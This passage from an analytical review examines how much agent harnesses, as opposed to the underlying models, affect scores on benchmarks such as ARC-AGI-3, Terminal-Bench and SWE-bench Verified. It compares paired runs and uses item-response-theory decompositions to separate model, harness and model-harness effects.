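| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.4 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 | 62% |

The gain also rises when measured in log-odds, from 0.8 to 1.6. But the benchmark has only 45 tasks, and the three gains are 8, 11 and 16 tasks. Even allowing for the shared tasks, the difference between the first and last gains has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. Correcting the grade of a single task would move a score by 2.2 points. The evidence that Claude Code outperforms CORE-Agent is much stronger than the evidence that its advantage grows.

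Donahue calls CORE-Agent a generic baseline in this comparison, but Kapoor and colleagues describe it as specialised, with prompts written for this benchmark. Claude Code therefore beat a harness made for the task. The rising gain may reflect training inside Claude Code, but Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data.

Donahue also looked for a general trend in 64 pairs of scores, each from one model run in two harnesses. For the 44 pairs with a capability index, the gap between harnesses rose by 0.24 points for each point of the index, or about 8 points over the whole range. This is weak evidence that gain rises with capability. Donahue gives no interval for the slope and describes the gap as roughly constant. For the SWE-bench pairs, Donahue compared each model's best and worst results, which inflates the gap and ignores which harness was fuller. The pairs also come from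 nine benchmarks, whose typical gaps range from 8 points on a set of web tasks to 31 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The trend could therefore depend on which models were tested on which benchmarks.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on games that are not fully public.

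| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

ARC Prize's summary compares 62.7% with 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gain is 35.9 points. That is still large for one of the strongest models available, and it contradicts the forecast that harness choice stops mattering for frontier models. Extra spending doesn't explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort).

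In the table, the gain falls almost one point for every point the baseline rises. This apparently strong inverse relation is mostly a ceiling effect, since every Provider Adapter score is close to 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 100% with a provider adapter, so a harness can add nothing more on these games.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, gained fewer points from similar harness changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and compacted its history. Sol gained 25 points, compared with 35.9 for Astra at the same effort setting. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different games and OpenAI was testing its own product.

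These gains come partly from keeping context that the official harness removed. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, but in OpenAI's test the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives models from every company the same interface, and now reports both scores.

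### A controlled test on the same games

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in two harnesses built on Codex. The general harness also works unchanged on mazes and command-line tasks. The specialised harness files observations by level and attempt, makes the model keep a written account of the game, and controls restarts, but it supplies no extra rules or solutions. The last column shows each model's token spending in the specialised harness as a multiple of its spending in the general one, by Rodionov's price-weighted measure.

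| Model and effort | General | Specialised | Gain in points | Share of missing score recovered | Token cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 |

The strongest configuration gained the fewest points, but it had only 10.4 points left to gain. At extra-high effort, where the two models can be compared directly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about the same number of points, although GPT-5.6 Sol started 20 points higher. GPT-5.5 also needed a much larger increase in spending, so at equal cost its gain might have been smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

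Rodionov tested one part of the specialised harness separately. The instructions already told the model to restart after losing a game and otherwise avoid restarting. Moving this decision into a script recovered 34% to 60% of the gap between a slightly improved general harness and the specialised one. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the script applied the rule.

At maximum effort on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% in OpenAI's version, 89.6% in Rodionov's general harness and 97.9% in the specialised one. The specialised harness therefore adds 8 points over the general harness but 85 over the official one. Rodionov's harnesses also gave the model a shell and images of the game, so the conditions were not identical.

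### Splitting a score into model, harness and pair

A statistical model can use all the runs on a leaderboard at once instead of picking out matched pairs. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. Bulut treats each run as a test-taker and divides its ability into three parts:

log-odds of success = M + H + D − b.

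The log-odds of success are M + H + D − b, where M is the model's ability, H is the harness's contribution, D is an adjustment for the pairing of model and harness, and b is the task's difficulty. Suppose M and b are both 1. In an average harness, with H and D at zero, the log-odds are 0 and the model succeeds half the time. A harness with H = 0.5 raises this to 62%. If that harness suits the model badly and D is −0.3, the rate is 55%.

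D is the interaction between model and harness. A purely additive statistical model sets D to zero for every pair, so each harness shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model. The gain in percentage points can still rise or fall with the baseline success rate. D includes any tendency of weaker models to gain more than that constant shift would produce.

Bulut estimated how much of the variation in ability comes from each part.

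| Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 with models and harnesses crossed | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 with models and harnesses crossed | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable because of the missing pairs. If a harness has run with only one model, and that model has run in no other harness, the data can't separate their effects. The method then divides the combined effect between them according to its assumptions about how much models and harnesses vary. The second row avoids this problem but has so few runs that the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench gives firmer estimates because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness and most runs include five attempts at each task.

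Bulut rejected the purely additive model on both benchmarks. But bad data can create false pair effects. Including two SWE-bench runs with broken files raised the estimated pair variance more than fivefold, because a run wrongly scored as zero looks like a very poor match between model and harness.

The pair share is only 4% because differences between very weak and very strong models dominate the total variance. Comparing the pair variance with the harness variance, which are 0.10 and 0.22 on Terminal-Bench, is more relevant to our question. If we swap one typical harness for another, the part of the change that all models share has a standard deviation of about 0.66 in log-odds. The part specific to one model has a standard deviation of about 0.45, or 11 percentage points near a 50% success rate. The effect of a harness could therefore differ between models by nearly as much as its typical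 size.

That is an upper limit on the true interaction, because D also includes random variation between runs and differences not shown in the labels, such as harness versions and numbers of attempts. Repeated SWE-bench submissions with the same model and harness names differed by more than measurement error can explain.

The additive part still predicts new combinations fairly well. Bulut predicted each Terminal-Bench run from the model's other runs and the harness's other runs, with an average error of 4.1 points. Using only the average of the model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, including the harness didn't reduce the error, which was 7.4 points with it and 7.2 without it.

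### Why estimates of the harness's share disagree

*How good is your harness?* also separates model and harness effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. This is hard to reconcile with Bulut's estimates, in which models vary about 3.3 times as much as harnesses in log-odds. A narrower selection of models could explain the disagreement. Abilities would differ much less among only the leading models, so the harness would account for a larger share of the variation.

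Gundlach and colleagues found that, among runs of a given cost, harnesses explain more of the variation in scores than models do. Using HAL data, they predicted the log-odds of each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, which explained 52% of the variance (adjusted R²). Adding an effect for each harness improved the prediction more than adding an effect for each model. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for cost probably removed part of the difference between models. Most of the harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from an easy benchmark.

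In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that the harness had almost no effect on task success. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses on simulated research tasks from eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. They estimated the models' abilities separately by asking them questions about the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires and applying item response theory to the answers. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

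The harness's small share is less surprising given how similar the two harnesses were. One was a ReAct loop and the other a loop with structured tool calls, and both used the same standardised tools. Comparing a command line with a product-level harness could give a very different figure.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested an extreme form of help by starting the model with part of a successful earlier run in its history. On a machine-learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In spectroscopy, chemical analysis and chemical synthesis planning, the model improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. This resembles the threshold account, except that task difficulty varies instead of model capability.

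### Testing whether the pair effect depends on capability

None of these four studies reports a test of whether the pair effect rises or falls with capability. Gundlach and colleagues fitted additive regressions and showed model-specific effects only in charts. On GAIA, switching from HAL's general harness to a specialised research harness helped some models and hurt others, while on a benchmark of scientific data analysis the specialised harness helped all of them. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that harnesses help expensive models more, but say they can't show this with their data. *How good is your harness?* reports that some harnesses work better with some models, but doesn't relate this to the models' strength. Ríos-García and colleagues give one overall share for the harness.

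Bulut's method estimates the size of the pair effects but assumes that they are unrelated to the model's ability. One of Bulut's examples shows how they might be related. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. EPAM's agent may require more ability than GPT-4o has, or its developers may have tuned it for Claude.

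A direct test would add one more term to the equation:

log-odds of success = M + H + kC + D − b.

C is the model's score on an outside capability index, and k is a separate slope for each harness. If k is lower for full harnesses than for minimal ones, weaker models gain more from the full harness after we allow for the limits of the percentage scale, and if k is higher, stronger models gain more.

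Bulut's variances roughly limit how steep these slopes could be. If capability explained every pair effect on Terminal-Bench, the difference between two typical harnesses would change by about 0.3 in log-odds for each unit of model ability. The gain from switching harnesses would then differ by 6 or 7 percentage points between a model that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 73% of the time. The small pair share is therefore compatible with a relation large enough to matter in practice, in either direction. The crossed part of the Terminal-Bench data, with 26 models and 18 harnesses, is much better suited to detecting such a relation than the SWE-bench Verified data, with ten models and ten harnesses.
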